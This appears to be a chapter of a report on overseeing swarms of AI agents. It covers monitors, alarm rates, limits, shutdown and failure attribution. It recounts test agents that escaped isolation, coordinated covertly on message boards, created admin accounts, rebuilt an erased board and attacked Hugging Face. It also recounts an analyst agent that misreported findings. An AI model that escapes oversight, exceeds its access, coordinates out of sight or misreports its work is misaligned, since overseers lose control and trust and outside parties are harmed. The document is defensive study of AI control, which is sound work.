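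A monitor that reads one transcript at a time would find three routine housekeeping tasks. The company loses the scans whether the agents planned the deletion together or never knew of one another. To catch the problem, the monitor has to read the three transcripts together, or follow the scans and record everything that happens to them. Following the scans is usually easier, because a company has fewer irreplaceable files than agent transcripts, but somebody has to decide beforehand which files matter.

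### Groups, contacts and totals

A supervisor needs a live list of groups, which the software can build from the formation records. Comparing this list with the agents that are running shows which agents belong to no group and which groups are still running past their end date. The list also has to include anything the agents start themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI found several cases where it was monitoring an agent but not the new jobs the agent had launched.

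The list covers only groups that somebody recorded, so the supervisor also needs a map of who is in contact with whom. Two agents are in contact if one messages the other or reads something the other wrote. A program can draw this map from the logs of shared services without understanding the messages. A cluster on the map that matches no listed group may be unauthorised. In July, a map could have shown 53 of OpenAI's test agents writing to the same place within three hours, when a list would have shown them working in isolation.

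The map needs a separate login for each agent, because an entry under a shared login doesn't show which agent made it. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same login for the internal software service. A cluster on the map is a reason to read the agents' messages before deciding whether to stop them, because the cluster alone doesn't prove what they are doing.

The supervisor also needs totals, because limits on single agents don't cap what they do together, as with the helpers that each kept to a $50,000 trading limit. An agent in two groups should count towards both groups' totals but only once in the total for the swarm. The software has to keep totals for the whole job, because a group's total disappears when the group does, and an agent that passes through five groups in a day would otherwise start from zero five times.

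### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company runs 1,000 groups a day and two of them are doing something seriously wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of bad groups and raises a false alarm for 1% of good ones. On an average day it flags 1.8 bad groups and 998 × 0.01 ≈ 10 good ones, about 12 alarms in all. Only 15% of them are real. In general, if b is the share of groups that are bad, c the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

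bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

| Bad groups caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Misses one bad group every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 12 | 15% | 5 days |
| 99% | 1% | 12 | 17% | 50 days |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3 | 64% | 5 days |
| 90% | 5% | 52 | 3% | 5 days |

Most alarms come from the 998 good groups, so catching more bad groups hardly changes how far staff can trust an alarm. Judging each group as one case reduces false alarms. If every group has five members and the monitor judges each member's transcript separately with the same 1% error rate, it raises about 50 false alarms a day instead of 10.

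Another remedy is to check in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four layers of automatic review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the first as activation probes, small programs that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and are set to miss little, even if that means some false alarms. A model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that looks suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case and can read earlier transcripts. For sensitive jobs, OpenAI adds a stage that compares the transcript with network records to decide whether to alert a person.

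Checking groups in two stages can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a simple first check catches 99% of bad groups and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, so it passes on 102 groups a day. A more thorough second check then flags 95% of the bad groups it receives and 2% of the good ones. Staff get about four alarms a day, nearly half of them real, and the two checks together still catch 94% of bad groups. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If they rely on similar models, they may miss the same bad groups.

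OpenAI also sends its reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. In the original example, where the monitor misses one bad group every five days, such a sample would find a missed group about every hundred days and add 49 reviews a day. A sample that small is therefore more useful for estimating how many bad groups the monitor misses than for stopping them. OpenAI sends activity from its largest training runs and from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewing model without using the probes.

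As described, the early stages start from one agent's activity, so three steps that each look harmless, taken by three different agents, might never reach an investigator. A company using such a system would still need the map and the totals.

Published alarm counts are hard to interpret. LLMBase's *openai coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports about 1,000 conversations with moderate alerts in one monitoring period at OpenAI, many of them from staff testing the system. None reached the highest severity, which could mean that nothing serious happened or that the monitor missed something serious.

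### Limits and their price

Limits work even when nobody recognises bad behaviour, but they also interrupt good work. The table lists suggested limits for the billing job, in the order an operator might set them.

| Limit | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 12 at a time | Work that could run in parallel has to wait |
| Depth of delegation | Helpers can't create helpers | An agent whose task is too large has to return it |
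| Handovers | 10 per task | A person has to deal with unusual cases |
| Spending | One token budget for the whole job | A wasteful group can use up the others' share |
| Lifetime | Groups end at 18:00 unless the owner extends them | Long tasks stop midway, and restarting them adds handovers |
| Isolation by default | No contact between groups unless the owner allows it | Groups repeat work and learn of corrections late |

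Limiting the depth of delegation can shrink a swarm more than limiting how many helpers each agent creates. If one agent starts the swarm and every agent can create five helpers, the swarm can reach 6 agents with one level of delegation, 31 with two and 156 with three. Cutting the number of helpers from five to four at three levels still allows 85 agents, while removing one level allows 31.

*Multi-agent patterns*, a lesson on the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, shows such limits in code. In its example, four agents investigate a payment service that is returning errors. Together they may make at most ten handovers and ten agent runs. The whole swarm has five minutes, and each agent's turn can last up to two. These time limits suit a quick diagnosis but would stop a database migration soon after it began.

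The same code checks for tasks that bounce between a few agents. It looks at the last six handovers and appears to require at least two different agents among them. Two agents passing a task back and forth would meet that requirement, so an operator who wants to catch this would need to require three.

Spending and lifetime limits have to apply to the whole job as well as to each group. If only the groups have limits, members can form a new group when the old one reaches its limit. Both limits also reduce the time an agent has to stray from its task. At OpenAI, agents with more compute for reasoning were more likely to join the unauthorised message board.

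Isolating agents from one another protects the most but also restricts their work the most. OpenAI meant its test agents to work separately, but they needed to install software, and the service that supplied it also connected them. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between security and usefulness. It has since removed the service from that research environment and now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines (simulated computers separated from the machine that hosts them), with two independent layers of network controls around them. Isolation by default therefore has to cover every service the agents share, including those nobody thinks of as a way to communicate.

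### Stopping the swarm

An operator who stops agents one by one may never catch up. Suppose 100 agents are running, each starts a helper every ten minutes on average, and the operator stops ten agents a minute. The swarm also gains ten agents a minute, so it never shrinks. It's better to work in this order:

1. Freeze new groups. The software refuses to start agents, add members to groups or launch scheduled jobs. The operator could then stop the 100 agents in ten minutes.

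2. Revoke shared permissions. These include database accounts, message channels and access to shared files. There are usually far fewer of them than agents, and revoking one affects every agent that uses it, including agents missing from the list.

3. Stop the members. The operator saves their transcripts and begins with the agents that have the widest permissions.

When a group closes normally, it settles its tasks before losing its permissions. In an emergency, the operator accepts some unfinished work, such as a batch with only 1,500 of its 4,000 records copied. The third step should follow the second quickly, because agents that lose access may look for another way in. Removing a channel without stopping the agents or changing their task may achieve little. When OpenAI erased a message board its agents were using, they built a new one.

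The quickest way to stop every member is to cut off access to the model that runs them. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that does this for the company's research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each job gets an identifier when it starts and sends it with every request to the model. The software that runs the model checks with the central system whether the job may continue, and refuses its requests once a person or a monitor has ended it. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the company caches earlier permissions to handle the number of requests.

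If the Control Room safety system itself fails, the software refuses all requests, so its failure also stops research. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this safeguard already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

Control Room ends jobs, but a group can have members from several jobs, as in July, so the operator would still need the map of contacts to know which jobs to end. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's underlying process may keep running after the job loses access to the model. At the billing company, the nightly job that removes duplicates doesn't need a model, so cutting off the agents would not stop it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system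 and no figures on how many jobs it has stopped because of false alerts.

Stopping one coordinator works only if no other agent can create agents or assign work. Even then, members may continue with the tasks they already have. The July swarm had many coordinators and carried on after the eleven main ones in the attack had all stopped. An orchestrator's transcript may be the only complete record of a group's members, so the operator should copy it first.

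After the last known member has stopped, the operator should keep watching for new writes to shared files and attempts to use revoked logins. Either suggests that the list of members was incomplete. OpenAI's containment took more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that every job using that family of research models had shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and stopped one more version of the model, which had been handling little traffic.

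### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. When agents overloaded the software service in early July, the leaders responsible for the response were still unaware of the board and its significance.

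On 27 June a security tool detected an agent probing the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the software service as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. Counting the agents that used the message board might have made the danger clearer than an investigation that began with one test.

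After the outage, OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had exploited, but the tests it then resumed still included the tasks that no model had ever solved. The company linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Monitors that read agents' written reasoning might have given an earlier warning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

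### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

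The rule depends on how staff classify an alert. OpenAI is therefore defining what triggers escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. It is also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert.

The 30 minutes cover only the decision. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a problem, and according to NDTV Profit the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes on its largest training runs. If the check, the notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, about an hour and a half could pass between an agent's action and the end of its access to the model, and Control Room's 35 seconds would be a tiny part of that.

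In September, an OpenAI model reached the internet during training, and a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider reports.

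In August, OpenAI said its monitors would have alerted its security team to the July swarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In October, it replayed the swarm's recorded behaviour through its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran this replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

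The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work. OpenAI says it used what it learned from investigating this incident to improve their ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved, so it was testing them on a case it had already studied. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. An early alert also prevents an attack only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

In its own experiments after the event, the company also found that agents given the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. It found too that the model it uses to review risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. These results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered, but they don't show how the safeguards would perform against a swarm that behaves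 differently.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's monitors could cover only 75–94% of the activity of internal agents running GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The article says METR had not checked OpenAI's later fixes. With that coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad groups it can see would catch about 68–85% of all bad groups, assuming they are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity.

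More outside evidence may follow. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, and METR will assess monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, but cautions that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. In one study, researchers were surprised to find that models that often reasoned about how evaluators would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

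### How many groups one person can supervise

Researchers who study human control of robots use a simple estimate called fan-out. If a robot can work for N minutes without attention and each check takes I minutes, one person can keep

N/I + 1

robots working. Suppose a group of agents can run for 55 minutes between checks and each check takes five minutes. One person could then supervise 12 groups, with no time for anything else.

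Alarms reduce that number quickly. If the same person also handles the 12 daily alarms from the earlier example at 30 minutes each, that takes six hours of an eight-hour day. The remaining two hours allow 24 checks, enough to check three groups hourly. If alarms arrive at random around the clock and one person is always on duty, about a quarter will arrive while that person is still working on another. In a swarm, though, they may well come in bursts, because agents in contact can misbehave together, so the software should combine alarms about connected agents into one case.

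Work on military robots suggests reducing how many decisions a person has to make. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, from an Australian Army journal, describes a proposal by Walker and colleagues that people guide only a few members of a swarm, chosen as leaders. In the Army's own project, which combines air and land robots, people set the order of movements, the means of communication and the priorities for surveillance, and the robots find targets together and report back. One person can then direct many machines, as long as the machines can work out the details among themselves.

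The article also warns that the connections between team members become harder to manage as their number and variety grow, and that one error can spread and grow within the team. People also can't use all the data the machines collect, and leaving some out may give them a false picture. These arguments concern how to organise command, so they don't show how many groups of AI agents one person can handle.

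AI agents may also be harder to supervise than drones. In the article's mapping example, a lost drone leaves a gap in the map, but when the billing agents lost 4,000 records, nobody noticed for two days. Guiding a swarm through its leaders also works less well when agents can choose their own, as they did in July. A supervisor who followed only the appointed leaders would have missed the founder's successor, which nobody had appointed.

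The billing company could measure the limit for its own staff during the pilot by planting faults, such as a missing batch or a group that has outlived its end date, and gradually giving each supervisor more groups. If a supervisor finds 19 of 20 planted faults with five groups but only 12 with ten, the company should stay close to five until the monitoring improves. It should repeat the measurement on a day with many alarms, when a real fault is easiest to miss.

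## Working out which agents caused a failure

After an operator stops a swarm that has done damage, somebody has to find out which agents' actions caused the damage. This is called attribution. Engineers need the answer to fix the right instruction or permission, and it is also evidence in disputes over who must pay. The agents may no longer be running by then, so the answer depends on what the software recorded while they were.

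### Records to keep

Every agent needs a unique identifier that is never reused. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose an "agent ID" for each running instance of an agent. The ID can include information such as which tools the agent may use, and it can link a helper to the agent that created it. If an agent splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and gives each to a different helper, an investigator can use these links to piece the task back together.

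The identifiers that most systems already have are less useful. A login token identifies the acting account to one service, but it doesn't connect an agent's activity across services or link helpers to their creator. Internet addresses change, and several users can share one. The five conversion agents in the billing job shared a database account, so the account alone doesn't show which of them acted.

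Names that agents choose for themselves can mislead too. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the swarm's projects, and learned only on their last visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. Until then, they were also unsure whether each name on the message board always referred to the same agent.

Standards for identifying agents have developed since Chan and colleagues wrote. According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), most of this work treats an agent as a running program rather than as a user. One reason is that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so nobody can recognise an agent by its behaviour. Under SPIFFE, an existing standard for naming software, each agent gets a certificate containing a name made up of its organisation's domain and a path. If the operator gives all five conversion agents the same path, their certificates identify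 the group but not the individual agent.

A certificate can also name the agent's owner. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver without showing the driver's name. *AI Identity* describes credentials that identify the agent and the person or organisation behind it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that ordinary cryptographic keys aren't enough, because they don't prove who is operating an agent or that its code is unchanged. Its prototype adds a biometric check of the operator and a cryptographic proof of which program ran. Identical copies would presumably produce the same proof of their code, so an investigator would still need an identifier for each instance.

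The table lists the records that would let someone reconstruct what a closed group did.

| Question | Record | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An instance identifier attached to every action | The conversion agent that ran a deletion |
| Which groups was it in at the time? | Every arrival and departure, with the time | The members of the approval group when it signed off |
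| Who gave it the task? | Every assignment, with the sender, recipient, wording and permissions | The orchestrator's brief to the conversion group |
| What had it read? | Every read of a shared file, with the version | Version 8 of the mapping file |
| What did it change? | Every write, as the receiving system saw it | The rows deleted from the new database |
| Who approved it? | Every approval, with the approver and what it covered | The reviewers who let the deletion run |

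Operators are more likely to log what agents write than what they read. Without a record of the reads, an investigator can see that one agent posted a bad instruction but not which agents acted on it.

The agents must not be able to change these records, so the software that runs them should write the log to storage where agents can't edit or delete anything. Each entry can also contain a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's text. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Even then, an investigator who had kept a copy of the latest hash somewhere else would notice.

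Storing the log on a system the agents use is risky even if they start with only ordinary access. OpenAI copied the July message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights in the service that held it. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had deleted or edited messages, but couldn't rule it out.

Detailed records also have drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that if a log of an agent's activity leaks, attackers can see which agents are worth targeting and which services they use. They suggest a trusted intermediary could hold the users' identities and reveal them only when there is a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They also doubt that linking every mouse click to an agent is feasible, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For the billing company, one entry per batch of copies would probably be enough, but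 each deletion should have its own entry.

### How well software finds the faulty step

Even complete records take a long time to read, so researchers have tested whether AI models can find the mistake that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer questions, often by searching the web. A program designed 126 of the teams, and people designed the other, a general-purpose team called Magentic-One.

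Three experts divided the runs among themselves, labelled each one with the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong, and then checked one another's labels. They looked for the decisive error, which they defined with a but-for test: but for this mistake, would the team have succeeded? If Z is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, a mistake is decisive when

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with the mistake corrected) = 0

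If several mistakes met this condition, the experts chose the earliest. The labelling took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. In one method, it read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step as the source of the failure. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right when it wasn't given the correct answer to the team's original question, since an investigator may not have that answer either.

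| Method | Right agent, program-designed teams | Right step, program-designed teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the program-designed teams, every method was worse than a random guess at finding the faulty step. The model named the right agent more often when it read the whole log, probably because it could compare the agents. Averaged over tests with and without the correct answer, the best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer. All three methods found almost none of the faulty steps in logs of 93 to 130 steps, and a swarm's log can be far longer.

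The scores for identifying the agent and the step measure different things. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in one run. If the agent at fault takes half of all the turns, a judge that picks a turn at random names that agent half the time. Engineers also need to know the step, because it shows them what to fix.

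### Results from 2026

Scores are higher on newer benchmarks, partly because of how researchers built them. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a much larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent systems. Its developers started with successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know where each error is, and each error passes the but-for test by design.

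Inserted errors can be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads the reasoning from one step at a time and never compares steps. In the two systems that record reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs from one of them. The classifier can't have followed a mistake from one agent to another, so it must have picked up something in the text of the inserted step. On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only by doing better on the inserted errors; it did worse on the natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on real failures. As one precaution, *BLADE* (2026) removes notes in the data that reveal where the error is before it tests a method.

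The original 184 runs, whose mistakes arose naturally, are still difficult to diagnose. In *DeFA* (2026), three models that read them one step at a time identified the right agent in 41–47% of runs and the exact step in 22–27%. The step they chose was within three steps of the right one in about 60% of runs. The logs from the program-designed teams have at most ten steps, though, so a margin of three either way covers most of a log.

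Looking for a single decisive error may be the wrong approach. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run can contain poor steps besides the one marked as decisive, and describes a collection of 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors, almost six per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts several faulty steps in one run and asks the model to explain each one and describe what the agent should have done. GPT-5.1 grades the explanations, and using GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead gave much the same ranking. This agreement is only weak evidence that the grading is accurate, since different models can make the same errors.

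Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, which isn't true of a swarm. If two conversion agents make mistakes in the same minute, deciding which came earliest depends on clocks that may not be synchronized. Attribution also depends on what the logs record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests attribution on execution traces, which can show more of what happened than the agents' conversation does.

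Automated attribution works better for finding patterns than for judging a single failure. When Zhang and colleagues counted the failures of Magentic-One, all three methods identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, which matched the experts' labels. The billing company could use a model to learn which role fails most over fifty migrations. For a single failure, it could treat the model's answer as a suggestion of where to start reading.

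### Four agents and one loss

Finding the steps that mattered still leaves the question of how much each agent contributed. Suppose the retry of batch 31 worked after all, and the 4,000 records disappeared later. The logs show that four agents were involved. Agent A wrote a rule in the mapping file that shortened the record numbers, so 4,000 bills ended up with the same numbers as other bills. Agent B ran the job that deletes duplicates, and the job deleted them. The job needed one approval before it could run, and agents C and D both approved it. In short,

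loss = A and B and (C or D)

Under the but-for test, an agent caused the loss if the loss would not have happened without its action. Without A's rule, the job would have found no false duplicates, and without B, it would not have run. But approval from either C or D was enough to let the job run, so it would still have run if only one of them had refused. By this test, A and B are causes and the reviewers are not, although the records would have survived if both reviewers had refused. Under Who&When's rule, only A would count, because A's error came first.

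Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a measure that doesn't clear everyone when several agents did the same thing. They call it the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on this agent. For A and B, k is 0, because the loss already depends on them, so each has a responsibility of 1. For C, k is 1, because D would have to refuse before the loss depended on C. C's responsibility is therefore 1/2, and D's is also 1/2. These numbers measure how close each agent came to being decisive. They add up to 3, so they can't be used as shares of the loss.

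The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives the agents shares that do add up to 1. If the four agents' actions are added one at a time, one of them completes the set needed for the loss. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its action completes the set.

Four agents can be arranged in 24 orders. C completes the set only if A and B are already there and D is not, which happens in the orders A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D. C's share is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and so is D's. A and B each complete the set in 10 of the other 20 orders, so each has a share of 10/24, or 5/12.

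| Method | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Shapley value, with C and D as one agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 for both | 1/3 for both | 1 |

In the last row, C and D count as one reviewer because they are copies of one model with the same instructions. The loss then requires all three remaining agents. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, and the reviewer is now also a cause under the but-for test. The review's share has doubled from 1/6 to 1/3, although the events are the same.

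Adding copies has the opposite effect. If n reviewers all approve and one approval is enough, their combined Shapley share is

2 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

With ten reviewers, that comes to 1/66, or about 1.5%. An operator could make a failed review look almost irrelevant by starting more copies of the reviewer. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the ten has a responsibility of 1/10, so adding reviewers again makes a careless one look less responsible.

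Whether to count C and D as one agent or two depends on whether they could have decided differently from each other. The company can test this by giving the same faulty job to many pairs of fresh copies. Suppose each copy approves it 10% of the time. If the copies decide independently, at least one of a pair approves it 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time, so if one approval is enough, a second reviewer nearly doubles the chance that a bad job goes through. Requiring both approvals would cut that chance to 1%. If the copies always agree, the chance is 10% under either rule and the second reviewer has no effect, so it makes sense to count them as one. Real copies usually fall somewhere in between, so neither count is exactly right.

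Overlapping membership also changes the result. Suppose A belonged to both the mapping and the approval group and gave the approval that C gave in the example. A and B together would then be enough to cause the loss, whether or not D approved. Each would have a Shapley share of 1/2, and D would have none, even though D did exactly the same thing as before. The degree of responsibility for D's approval would stay at 1/2, because this measure compares individual actions, and D's approval would have been decisive if A had withheld its own. An investigator should therefore list the actions before deciding how to group them into agents.

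None of these measures shows who was at fault. B ran a job it had been told to run and gets the same share as A, which wrote a wrong rule. The measures also depend on what would have replaced each action, and this calculation assumes a correct rule would have replaced A's. If the company reruns the mapping task 20 times with new copies and 15 of them shorten the record numbers, replacing A would probably not have helped, and the company should look at the instructions or the old database's documentation.

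### Tracing the July message board

Investigating the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face required the same work for about 1,200 agents. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. The team used about $400,000 of them, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI also raised the team's limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which few outside investigators could count on.

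The first two visits gave an incomplete picture. OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and had AI agents look for the action that posted each one. This identified the writers of only three of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and found the writers of a quarter of them. The researchers and OpenAI concluded that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

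Before the third visit, OpenAI gathered a new set with a simpler search, for every agent that had touched the main message board. The researchers ran their test again on 100 new messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before the message appeared | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a restart had erased that part of its record | 2 |
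| Found the agent or its script, but not the moment of writing | 2 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The published counts add up to 101, so one message probably appears twice. They still show that agents in the new set wrote nearly everything on the board, though with one untraced message in a sample of 100, the true untraced share could be about 5%. In the two cases where a restart had erased part of the record, the agent's reasoning mentioned messages under its own name that it didn't remember sending. An investigator relying on that agent's account would have missed those messages.

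Attribution also requires knowing the order of events, and the transcripts did not record when each action happened. The team looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them again, in about 139,000 trials. The typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but one was about nine hours off. Errors were largest near the start and end of a transcript and wherever known times were rare.

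The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the most important messages that agents had written and read, and to rate from 1 to 5 how much each message changed what its reader did next. This comes closer to attribution than counting messages does, but the ratings are one model's judgement. The team couldn't test them by rerunning the swarm without a particular agent, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

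Reruns would have helped show whether the agent that founded the main board caused everything that followed. It looks like a cause because its request for help drew in most of the others, but agents were already using another board and might well have gathered there if the founder had never posted. In that case, the founder would not count as a cause under the but-for test, for the same reason that C does not.

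Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, did most of the reading. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The researchers think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say people alone could not have done the work in the time available.

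The investigators didn't notice the model lying about what it had read, but they aren't confident that they would have. According to the magazine Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. Future investigators could reduce the risk by using a model from a different developer, and by planting known events in some of the transcripts and counting how many the model reports.

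The billing company could run the sampling test during the pilot. It could pick 100 changes to the new database at random and ask an engineer to find the agent, assignment and approval behind each one. Any changes the engineer couldn't trace would show which missing records to add before something goes wrong.

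## Deciding which people and companies must answer

Even when an investigator has identified every agent that helped cause a loss, a person or company must still explain it, repair it and pay for it. Agents own nothing, courts can't summon them, and their group may have dissolved before anyone noticed the damage. Knowing each agent's exact share of the cause wouldn't settle who must answer, because those shares don't show who was at fault and they leave out people, such as whoever allowed the job in the billing example to delete records.

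Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The accountable party isn't always to blame. A shop owner may have to pay for damage that a careless employee causes, even if the owner chose and supervised the employee well.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person's action, or failure to act, helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person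 acted willingly and with enough knowledge.

Thompson's questions narrow down who must answer at the billing company. The engineer started the migration and knew that agents could delete records. A database administrator opened the account that the agents used, but may not have known what it was for. Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have found out, so an engineer who never checked the record counts couldn't use it as an excuse. Blaming everyone would include the accountant who found the loss, and blaming the people at the top would make the chief executive responsible for a rule in a mapping file.

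When a swarm loses records, there may be no person to hold responsible, because everyone involved may have made a sensible choice and the agents took the step that lost the records. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes this problem for machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that neither can, even in principle, predict how a learning machine will behave, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

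The usual reply is that developers and operators are still answerable for the agents they start, because being answerable doesn't require predicting the particular act. Somebody who lights a bonfire in a dry field can't know which barn will burn, but does know that fires spread. A company that starts a thousand agents whose behaviour it can't predict has also chosen to take a kind of risk it knows about. OpenAI couldn't have predicted that one agent would post a request for help late on 8 July, but its staff had already seen agents using message boards in May and June.

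This reply justifies compensation better than it justifies blame. If a company took every sensible precaution and its agents did something entirely new, it may be unfair to blame anyone there, and Matthias would be right on that point. The company can still owe its victims an explanation and compensation. Many countries already make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness, and that rule doesn't require anyone to have predicted the injury.

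### The operator answers for the whole swarm

One position is that whoever runs the swarm should answer for everything it does. The operator decided to use agents, set their task and granted their permissions, hoping to save money. Customers could hold the company they deal with responsible without having to find out which agent deleted a record. The rule would also give the operator a reason to keep groups small and watch them closely. Economists defend employers' liability for their employees on similar grounds, since the employer is usually well placed to take precautions.

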